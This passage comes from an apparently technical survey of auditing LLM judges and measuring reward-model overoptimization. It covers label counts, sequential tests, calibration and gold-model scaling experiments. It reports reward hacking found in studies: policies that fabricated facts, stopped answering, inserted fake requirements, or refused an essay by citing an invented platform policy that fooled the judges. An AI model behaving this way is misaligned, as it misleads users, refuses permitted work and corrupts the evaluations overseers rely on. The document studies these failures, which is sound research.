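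The judge therefore did about as well as another person on this sample. Eshuijs and colleagues had picked responses with a wide range of judge scores, which tends to raise both alphas, so the comparison between them is more informative than either value alone. The figures also pool responses from different training steps, so they could mask a drop in agreement late in training. On the two advice-giving tasks, the judge rated responses as less harmful than the authors did, so the paper uses it only for relative changes. More importantly for drift, the reward came from a different judge, Llama-3.1-8B, which they checked only against a second language model, with low agreement.

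*PROBE* (2026) audited a judge that contributed to the reward. The judge decided whether tool-using agents had broken any of four rules. Two authors labelled 208 cases and disagreed on one. Of the other 207, the judge marked 77% as violations, while the two authors marked 20%.

| | People: violation | People: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: violation** | 38 | 121 |
| **Judge: no violation** | 4 | 44 |

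The judge agreed with people in 82 of 207 cases, or 40%. Random guessing with the same label rates would give 34% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.08. The people agreed with each other almost perfectly, so a vague task doesn't explain the judge's disagreement with them. The judge caught 38 of the 42 real violations, so measuring only its sensitivity would not have revealed the problem.

Both audits come from research experiments in which the authors were the raters. They show that such checks are practical with 150 to 200 labels, but neither set of agreement figures shows how the judge's accuracy changed between checkpoints.

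### How many labels an audit needs

Tracing a change takes more labels than a single check. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from p₁ to p₂ with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the developer needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

labels at each checkpoint. For a fall from 80% to 70%, this is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290. A fall from 80% to 75% needs about 1,090. If a very large sample has already fixed the starting agreement at 80%, about 140 labels at the later checkpoint are enough to detect the fall to 70%. By this standard, the 150 responses from Eshuijs and colleagues are too few to split by training step.

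These numbers apply to independent answers, but answers to the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on ten tasks from each of 40 software repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced a false difference in 18.8% of the simulations, while grouping them by repository produced one in 3.5%. Labeling one or two answers to each of many prompts is therefore safer than labeling whole groups of 16.

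### Auditing repeatedly

If a developer runs 20 independent audits at the 5% level and the judge never drifts, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. The chance is somewhat lower when every audit uses the same starting sample for comparison. Testing each checkpoint at the 0.25% level reduces the overall chance to at most 5%, but increases the number of labels needed per checkpoint from 290 to about 550.

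Sequential tests let the developer check the results as often as they like. They work like a bet against the judge. The developer starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × residual after each label. If the judge's score is 0.8, a good answer has a residual of +0.2 and multiplies the stake by 0.9, while a bad answer has a residual of −0.8 and multiplies it by 1.4. When the judge is right that 80% of such answers are good, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 1, so the bet has no expected gain. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If only 55% of the answers are good, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 35 labels.

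Ameur and colleagues compute a sequential interval for an agent's success rate by averaging bets of different sizes in both directions. They simulated 200 streams of 3,000 outputs and checked the intervals after each output. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of streams, compared with 99.5% for the sequential intervals, which were wider on average.

Their guarantee requires a constant success rate, so it applies only to a frozen agent. The bet described above tests whether the mean residual is zero at every checkpoint, which can remain true while the policy improves. It is therefore valid as an alarm during training, provided the developer draws answers at random and sets the size of each bet before seeing the label. The alarm becomes slower after a long period without drift. After 200 labels on a calibrated judge, the stake has typically shrunk to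 about 0.03, so a later alarm needs roughly twice as many labels.

### Correcting the average score

An audit can also estimate how good the policy now is. The judge scores N answers cheaply, people label n others from the same checkpoint, and the estimate is

estimated quality = mean judge score on the N answers + mean residual on the n answers.

This is a simple form of what statisticians call prediction-powered inference. Suppose the judge's mean score on 10,000 unlabelled answers is 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.20. On 200 labelled answers the mean residual is −0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.40. The estimate is 0.78 − 0.13 = 0.65. Its standard error is

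√(0.20² / 10,000 + 0.40² / 200) = 0.028,

so the 95% interval runs from 0.59 to 0.71. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

Without the judge, 200 labels with the same share of good answers would give 0.65 ± 0.066. Using the judge reduces the margin to 0.056, which would otherwise take about 84 more labels. This benefit depends on the judge's scores still being related to the labels. If the judge could no longer separate good answers from bad ones but its scores varied as much as before, the margin would be 0.072, and the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

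The interval also assumes that the calibration map was fitted on other data. If the same labels are used to fit and correct the map, the interval must include the uncertainty in the map. Landesberg and Narayan found that intervals treating the map as exact contained the true value in only 15% to 52% of runs, and did worse when a smaller share of the answers was labelled. When they refitted the map on many resampled datasets and added the residual correction, the intervals contained the true value in about 95% of runs.

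*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares residual correction with the error-rate formula given earlier. It does not cover changes in the distribution of answers, which it leaves to future work. An audit avoids that problem when estimating the average score if its labelled answers come from the current checkpoint.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

Labelling every policy from scratch is expensive, so Landesberg and Narayan test whether a calibration map fitted on one policy still works on others. They fit an increasing map from judge scores to labels on a base policy's answers, optionally with answer length as a second input. For each other policy, they generate new answers, apply the map, label a small sample and test whether the mean difference between the labels and the map's predictions is zero. If it is, they keep the map. Otherwise they refit it or decline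 to report an absolute quality score for that policy.

The benchmark compares five policies on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5 supplied the labels in place of people. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The map passed the test for the same model with a new random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a policy instructed to write unhelpful, confusing answers, where the mean residual was −0.31. The map's estimate for these answers was about 0.79, and the corrected value was about 0.48.

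The failure here was very large and had a known cause. None of the five policies had trained against the judge, so the benchmark doesn't show how soon the test would detect an exploit that grows gradually. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy. With a residual standard deviation of 0.40, 50 labels give an 80% chance of detecting a mean residual of about −0.16, and 200 labels give the same chance of detecting one of about −0.08. When a policy passes, the judge may still have a smaller mean error on its outputs, or positive and negative errors that cancel.

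Another of their experiments shows why old labels are risky. They varied the share of positive labels in the fitting data while the test data stayed about 51% positive. The fitted estimate was 0.14 too low with 30% positives and 0.14 too high with 70%. The error-rate formula stayed within 0.007 on average because the judge's true- and false-positive rates hadn't changed. During reinforcement learning, both the share of good answers and the error rates can change, so neither method is safe without labels from the current policy.

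### Weighted conformal calibration

Conformal methods give each answer an interval instead of a corrected score. In the basic version, the developer records the absolute error |label − score| on a set of labelled answers and finds the cutoff that, say, 90% of the errors don't exceed. The interval for a new answer is its score plus or minus that cutoff. It contains the true label at least 90% of the time on average, if the new answers come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

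*Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* introduces RoWCI (Robust Weighted Conformal Inference) for cases where the distribution has changed. RoWCI gives more weight to labelled answers that resemble the new ones. Almost every text is unique, so comparing whole texts would be unreliable. RoWCI therefore reduces each text to a *judgement state*, a short description with few possible values. The paper's abstract reports that when the model, the response policy or the topic changed, RoWCI's coverage was closer to the target than that of other calibration methods.

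In the earlier example with derivations and short answers, every answer scores 0.80, but 90% of derivations and only 40% of short answers are correct. A set of 100 labelled answers contains 80 derivations and 20 short answers, so 80 answers are correct, with an error of 0.2, and 20 are incorrect, with an error of 0.8. For a 75% target, the cutoff is 0.2 and the interval is 0.6 to 1. If the policy now writes 70% short answers, that interval covers only 55% of the labels on its answers. RoWCI would weight each labelled derivation by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and each short answer by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. With these weights, errors of 0.2 make up only 55% of the total weight, so the cutoff rises to 0.8 and the interval becomes 0 to 1. This interval is valid again but doesn't help identify good answers.

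*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) uses RoWCI during training. At every iteration, it generates extra answers from the current policy and trains a small classifier to distinguish their judgement states from those of the labelled answers. The classifier's output gives the new weights without any new labels. In a toy task with GPT-2-small, the intervals contained the true reward about 93% of the time, against a 90% target. The intervals were wide, averaging 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The coverage figure is an average over all of training, so coverage could have been lower near the end.

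The method assumes that answers in the same judgement state are equally likely to be good before and after the policy changes. In the example, the weights correct for a larger share of short answers, but not for a drop in the accuracy of short answers. An exploit can cause such a drop if it produces bad answers with the same judgement state as good ones, and only new labels would reveal it. *CS-WCP* (2026), which describes a related method, also cautions that correct coverage doesn't make a judge unbiased or accurate.

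### Warning signs without labels

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, but not whether it has moved towards better answers or overrated ones. Very small values do give some assurance, because by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any set of answers can change by at most √(KL/2). At 0.005 nats per answer this is 0.05, so the mean residual, which lies between −1 and 1, can change by at most 0.10. From 2 nats upwards the bound is uninformative, so at the distances common in training, KL can suggest when to audit but can't replace the audit.

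Length is more directly connected to judge errors. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of task records but 18% to 48% in the longest third. The analysis doesn't establish that length caused the difference. Longer answers also don't always mean drift. In one of Agnihotri and Kapoor's runs, answers grew longer while the gap between reward and true accuracy, measured with an answer key, stayed flat.

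Checking the scores can show when a calibration map is being applied to scores unlike those it was fitted on. Landesberg and Narayan raise a warning when more than 5% of a policy's scores fall outside the range of the labelled data. They also compare the distributions of old and new scores. Both checks miss bad answers that receive high scores within the usual range.

Disagreement between judges can help a developer choose which answers to label, since Li found that it marks difficult cases. Li also found that keeping weak judges in a panel improved the panel's probabilities once labelled data were available for calibration. Without labels, agreement is harder to interpret because judges often share errors. Ameur and colleagues show that a developer can in theory recover the true success rate from three judges without any labels if the judges' errors are independent given the task record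 and the true outcome. As the simulated judges' errors became more correlated, the average error of this estimate rose from 0.0085 to 0.034, while the error from auditing 10% of the outputs stayed below 0.01. Sampling one judge repeatedly doesn't solve this, since Yang and colleagues found that repeated samples add little when their errors are correlated. New disagreement between a second judge and the one supplying the reward is a good reason to audit, but continued agreement could mean that the policy is exploiting errors in both.

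## Measuring overoptimization with a gold reward model

To learn how overoptimization depends on reward model size or the amount of training data, researchers need many checkpoints from many runs. Auditing twenty checkpoints from each of ten runs would take 58,000 human labels, at 290 per audit.

Many studies therefore replace human labelers with a large, fixed reward model, the *gold* model, and treat its scores as the truth. Researchers use it to label the training data for a weaker *proxy* reward model, optimize against the proxy, and then score the resulting answers with the gold model. Labeling then requires only computing time, so they can score as many answers as they like at any step of the optimization.

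### The original experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 or 6 billion parameters, already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system from OpenAI. The proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

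Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons for the proxy reward models and held back 10% for testing. For each comparison, they sampled two answers to the same prompt from the policy and labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The labels did not include the size of the difference in scores.

They optimized against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm that GRPO simplifies. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone, draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Keeping only the winner changes the distribution of answers too, and the KL divergence from the original policy is

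KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000.

Because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary, Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0. They also scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. The proxies were miscalibrated because they were trained on all-or-nothing labels, which treat a narrow win like a clear one. To correct this, the researchers multiplied each proxy's scores by the constant that made its preference probabilities best fit the gold model's on held-out pairs. This amounts to a Platt fit with a slope and no intercept. They made all these adjustments after the runs, so they didn't affect training.

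One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are noisy, though, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts. For this riddle, the best of 30,000 answers was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it above the sponge, which also suggests that a gold model can overrate a bad answer.

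Later studies use the same design with different models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used open models, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 1.3 billion parameters. In some runs they also flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. They explain that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy to mimic human preferences, which are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. For the same reason, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) switches from an 8-billion-parameter gold model to GPT-4.1 Nano when the policy and proxy grow to about 3 billion parameters.

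### Two formulas

Gao and colleagues found that average gold reward follows a simple curve when plotted against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The positive constants α and β are fitted separately for each method and proxy. A larger α makes the initial gain faster, and a larger β makes the gain fade and reverse sooner.

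Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning also extrapolated from small to large distances, but this was a weaker test because they had already seen the large-distance data when they chose it. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope goes to infinity as d approaches zero.

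To find where gold reward peaks under reinforcement learning, set the derivative to zero:

R′(d) = α − β ln d − β = 0, so d* = exp(α/β − 1).

At that distance ln d* = α/β − 1, so the bracket in the formula equals β and the peak gold reward is

R(d*) = βd*.

With α = 1 and β = 0.35, for example, the gold reward peaks at d* = exp(1.857) ≈ 6.4, or a KL divergence of about 41 nats, where it is 0.35 × 6.4 ≈ 2.2. The gold scores have unit variance, so this is a gain of 2.2 standard deviations.

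| KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.51 |
| 25 | 5 | 2.18 |
| 41 | 6.4 | 2.24 |
| 64 | 8 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.94 |
| 303 | 17.4 | 0 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. Between 25 and 64 nats, gold reward stays within 3% of its maximum, or about 0.06 standard deviations. That is roughly the standard error of a mean over 290 answers, so an audit of that size couldn't locate the peak. By 303 nats, however, gold reward has lost its entire gain.

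The peak's position is also hard to predict from the early part of a run because it depends exponentially on α/β. If β were 0.30 instead of 0.35, the peak would move from 41 to 106 nats and the gold reward there would rise from 2.2 to 3.1.

The rise and fall in gold reward is better established than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested the reinforcement learning formula on methods such as DPO (direct preference optimization), which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The gold reward was the share of comparisons that the policy's answers won, as judged by GPT-4. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

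The same pattern appears when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer should meet. In a medical training run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

### Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. Gao and colleagues use two of them, the regressional and extremal effects, to interpret α and β.

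The regressional effect arises because selecting for a noisy measure also selects for the noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with proxy score x, the average gold score is then

x · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the noise has half the variance of the gold scores, the fraction is 2/3, so answers with a proxy score of 3 have an average gold score of 2. High proxy scores are therefore too high on average, but a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average. A calibration map that multiplies every score by 2/3 would remain correct however strongly the policy selected for high proxy scores.

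The extremal effect occurs when selection moves into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the model may learn to reward length itself. The policy then writes answers that are longer than is useful. A calibration map fitted on the original answers cannot correct this, because those answers contain no examples of the problem.

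In Gao and colleagues' runs, the proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d. They interpret the gap between the proxy score's slope and α as the regressional effect, because this loss is present from the start and grows steadily. They attribute β mainly to the extremal effect, because the kind of noise in the formula above can't make gold reward fall as the proxy score rises. Both attributions are interpretations of fitted curves, since they didn't measure the two effects separately. The distinction matters in practice because, in their analysis, repeated rounds of retraining reduce only the loss from β.

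*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how far the noise argument extends. In the paper, the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error. As the KL penalty weakens, the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit if three conditions hold: the error is independent of the true reward, both have light tails (extreme values are exponentially rare), and the true reward has no upper limit.

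If the error has heavy tails, a KL penalty offers no such guarantee. By giving a very small probability to answers with enormous errors, a policy can raise its average proxy reward to any level with almost no increase in KL divergence, while its true reward hardly changes.

Existing reward models don't seem to have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of these models scored very highly. Using the highest-scoring sequence for 1% of answers would increase the KL divergence by about 13 nats and raise the average proxy reward by only about 0.02.

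If a proxy's errors are independent of the answers, whatever their distribution, selecting answers by a score threshold can't lower average quality below the starting level, because a better answer is always at least as likely to clear the threshold. The reinforcement learning formula eventually falls below zero, which suggests that a proxy's errors depend on what the answers contain.

Two proxies with equal accuracy can have different systematic errors, and policies trained against them can learn to exploit those errors. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen proxy and a Llama proxy on comparisons from the same pool, matched their accuracy at 79.8%, and then trained policies against each. With the Qwen proxy, the policies invented details about nonexistent books, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of test questions. With the Llama proxy, the two policies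 learned to avoid answering. The share of ordinary factual questions they left unanswered rose from 10% to 67% for one and from 21% to 98% for the other.

### Reward-model size and accuracy

Larger proxies were more robust to overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments. With the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 training comparisons, α under reinforcement learning was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The formula for the peak therefore implies that with a larger proxy, the policy can move further and reach a higher gold reward before that reward declines.

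In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a similar benefit for judges that write out a verdict. They trained policies to write stories, using a 32-billion-parameter gold judge and proxy judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the 14-billion-parameter judge gave the best result among judges that only named the better story, so using a judge larger than the policy still helped.

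Accuracy on a fixed test set was a less reliable guide. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, judges that reasoned before their verdict agreed with the gold labels more often at every size, but judges that answered directly produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. In a separate test, an earlier checkpoint of a reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, was a better source of reward than a later one with 82.3%.

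The comparison doesn't show that reasoning itself was the problem. The two kinds of judge were trained with different methods, and the gold judge also answered directly, so it may have favoured policies trained by judges like itself. When Raychev and colleagues used a different, larger judge to compare the best outputs, it preferred those from the direct-answer judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is inconclusive.

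### Comparisons and policy size

Gao and colleagues' proxies, whatever their size, learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Guessing gives a validation loss of ln 2 = 0.693, and training on 2,000 comparisons reduced this only to 0.686. Four passes through the same comparisons gave 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. The extra passes also did not improve gold reward after optimization, so repeating old comparisons was no substitute for adding new ones.

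Above this threshold, more data always helped, although Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data. Wang and colleagues measured the share of the proxy gain that the gold reward didn't match. When they selected the best of 64 answers, this share was 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000, so the second fourfold increase in data helped less than the first.

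The effect of policy size is less clear. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters optimized against the same proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. They had expected a larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner.

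Raychev and colleagues saw earlier peaks with larger policies when the judge was a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model. The gold rating peaked around step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy and around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy, while the two smaller policies peaked near the end of the recorded 460 steps. A direct-answer judge of the same size didn't clearly produce this pattern, and larger policies kept reaching higher gold ratings. These results are hard to compare with Gao and colleagues' because Raychev and colleagues located the peak in training steps, while Gao and colleagues located it in KL. Gao and colleagues also tested only two policy sizes, so it would be unwise to assume that a stronger policy is no more likely to overoptimize its judge.

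### What a KL penalty changes

In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty made the policy stop moving earlier but didn't improve the gold reward at any given KL distance from the initial policy. Its effect on gold reward was therefore like ending the run early. At the same distance, the proxy score was higher with the penalty, so the gap between proxy and gold was wider. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

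Coste and colleagues found that a strong enough penalty prevented overoptimization of a single proxy but considerably lowered the final gold reward. With 25% of labels flipped, the penalty weight had to be 0.2. When the reward was the lowest score from five proxies trained from different random seeds, a weight of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss of gold reward.

A penalty can also hide overoptimization by keeping gold reward from falling. Wang and colleagues trained for 600 steps with a penalty weight of 0.005. In one run, gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the proxy reward kept rising. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the proxy gain was not matched by a gain in gold reward, depending on the policy and proxy. When they lowered the weight to 0.001, gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations after its peak, compared with at most 0.007 at weights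 of 0.01 and 0.05. A developer who waits for quality to fall may therefore not notice that the judge's scores are already far too high.

KL is also a poor scale for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same gain, partly because training changes many features of the answers that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward rather than KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold reward.

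### How far a set of comparisons can take a policy

Gao and colleagues' formulas contain no term for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they found that the best achievable gold gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

The smaller of K and ln M sets the limit. If K is smaller, the policy could usefully move further, but if ln M is smaller, the comparisons don't provide enough information to guide the policy further, and more movement risks overoptimization.

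Their mathematical model treats training as a selection problem. Each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation τ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. Someone collects the M comparisons in advance, without knowing which answers are good. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can then gain more than

τ√(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

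The proof bounds the gain once by the KL budget and once by the data.

For the KL budget, they use a general inequality that limits how much an average can change when a distribution moves by K nats. With normally distributed rewards, it gives

gain ≤ K/λ + λτ²/2 for every λ > 0.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2K)/τ, where it equals τ√(2K). This also explains the square root of KL in Gao and colleagues' formulas.

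The M comparisons in the data involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is the average. At best, the policy can choose the highest-reward answer among the roughly 2pM it has information about. The best of that many normal draws exceeds the average by at most τ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) in expectation. Both limits apply, so the smaller one holds.

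Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can nearly reach this limit. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers takes at most M comparisons and reveals their full ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws a random group of about e^K relevant answers from this set, or all of them if there are fewer, and picks the highest-ranked. This uses at most K nats. The method runs out of ranked answers after about ln(p√(2M)) nats, roughly half of ln M when M is large, so its gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. The result also holds for noisy labels, though the constant depends on the amount of noise.

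The proxy in this construction scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so its average score for any policy equals that policy's average gold reward. This is the calibration property described at the start, applied to rewards. A policy can't overoptimize such a proxy, and gold reward stops rising once the policy has used all the information in the comparisons. Real proxies lack this property on unfamiliar answers, so the theorem gives an upper bound on gold reward but doesn't describe how gold reward falls under overoptimization.

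To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A fixed policy generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt. They varied the proxies' training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by changing the number of prompts. For each proxy, they selected the best of n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gain in gold reward at any n.

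For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a linear fit in √ln M explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The √ln M fit remained close when they randomly flipped about a third of the labels, more often for close calls, and when they replaced best-of-n with a calculated version of the policy that KL-penalized training would ideally produce.

The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. For the smallest proxy, a line in ln M explained 99.0% of the variance, and the difference from the square-root fit was not statistically significant. The difference was significant for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. Either fit implies steeply diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues didn't train a policy or use human labels, and gold scores were not quite normally distributed for four prompts they examined.

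Under this law, ln(pM) has to rise by one to make another nat of movement useful, so the number of labelled comparisons has to grow by a factor of at least e, or about 2.7. In the ranking construction, where only about √(2M) answers appear in the comparisons, the factor is e², or about 7.4.

| Useful movement (nats) | Minimum relevant comparisons, pM | Limit on gold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74 | 3.2τ |
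| 6 | 201 | 3.5τ |
| 10 | 11,000 | 4.5τ |
| 15 | 1.6 million | 5.5τ |

If 1% of the compared answers are relevant to a typical prompt, 100,000 comparisons support at most 7.6 nats and a gain of 3.9τ. Another 172,000 comparisons would add one nat and raise the maximum gain by only 0.25τ.

These figures count only the KL from changes that improve the choice of answers. Reinforcement learning also increases KL through changes that don't affect reward, so a developer with 100,000 comparisons shouldn't use 7.6 nats as the stopping point for a run. The theorem also assumes that the comparisons were chosen in advance. Aouad and colleagues leave open how the limit changes when each batch depends on the results of earlier ones, as it does when a developer labels the policy's latest answers during training.

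## How far a gold model can stand in for people

The experiments in the previous section treat the gold model's score as the truth. If human labels, gold scores and proxy scores are all on one scale, the proxy's error splits into two parts:

human − proxy = (human − gold) + (gold − proxy).

A gold-model experiment measures only the gold model's score minus the proxy's. Suppose people would rate an answer 1 out of 9, but both models rate it 9. The experiment then shows no overoptimization, although the proxy overrates the answer by 8 points.

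Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their setup does not capture the gap between labels and what people actually want. Raters may, for instance, choose answers that only appear to do what they asked, and a policy can exploit that gap too. The paper gives the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. It also warns that the results may not transfer to real settings if reward models' errors are substantially correlated.

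### A policy that learned to refuse

Liu and colleagues trained policies that earned high gold rewards with useless answers. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model that scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of its scores. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then trained with GRPO to match its scores.

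These judges supplied the reward for three policies, built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

When policies were trained with non-reasoning judges, their gold reward rose and then fell, while most eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained on. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak. Liu and colleagues tried four KL penalty weights with the largest judge, and none prevented the fall.

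With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold reward rose slowly at first and then quickly after about 700 to 1,000 steps. A rising gold reward is the usual sign of success in a gold-model experiment, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the Llama policy had learned to refuse. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits to change in order to succeed, it wrote that platform policy forbade writing text. It then added a line marking the end of the response, praised its own refusal and made up a policy that banned this exact request. It did this consistently across the 100 examples the researchers inspected.

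In its written reasoning, the gold judge accepted the made-up policy as real and found no adversarial content, and it gave the refusal a 9. It was already under instructions to rate answers designed to win high scores as very poor. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this pattern, without success.

Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict which judges would lead to this outcome. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha on 738 test examples.

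| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 0.878 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 0.897 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained with GRPO only | 0.851 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, trained with GRPO only | 0.860 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitating the gold judge | 0.859 | kept rising |
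| 8B, reasoning, imitating the gold judge | 0.893 | kept rising |

The two 4B judges differ by less than 0.01 in agreement, but only the one trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning produced policies with lasting high gold reward. A likely explanation, which the study didn't test directly, is that this judge also picked up the gold judge's weaknesses, so a policy that learned to fool it could also fool the gold judge. The test examples came from the same collection as the judges' training data, so they probably contained few made-up policies, if any.

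The exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in the training. In this study, GPT-4.1 compared each model's answers with those of a baseline model on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark. The Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on a set of harder prompts, mostly about software and maths.

Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% and 86.2% on the two sets. It inserted extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as part of the user's request. The Qwen policies didn't reach comparable benchmark scores, so the evidence for transfer to GPT-4.1 comes from one base model.

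Liu and colleagues used no human raters, so they judged these answers to be bad from their own reading. That is enough for a refusal to write an essay, but it might not be for a subtler exploit. Gao and colleagues expected their own models to be too weak to manipulate a reward model, and warned that their formulas might break down once policies could. The policy that produced the exploit in Liu and colleagues' study had only 8 billion parameters.

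### Noise and disagreement among raters

Gold models are also more consistent than people. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), paid labelers agreed with each other on which of two summaries was better 66.9% of the time. Gao and colleagues always labeled the answer with the higher gold-model score as the better one. They had tried drawing labels at random, with probabilities based on the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier.

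Random errors make a proxy worse by weakening the signal in its training data. If raters flip a fraction ε of labels at random, an answer that should win with probability p wins a share

ε + (1 − 2ε)p

of the recorded comparisons. With 25% of labels flipped, an answer that should win 90% of the time wins only 70%. Its lead over an even split has halved, so measuring that lead equally well takes roughly four times as many labels.

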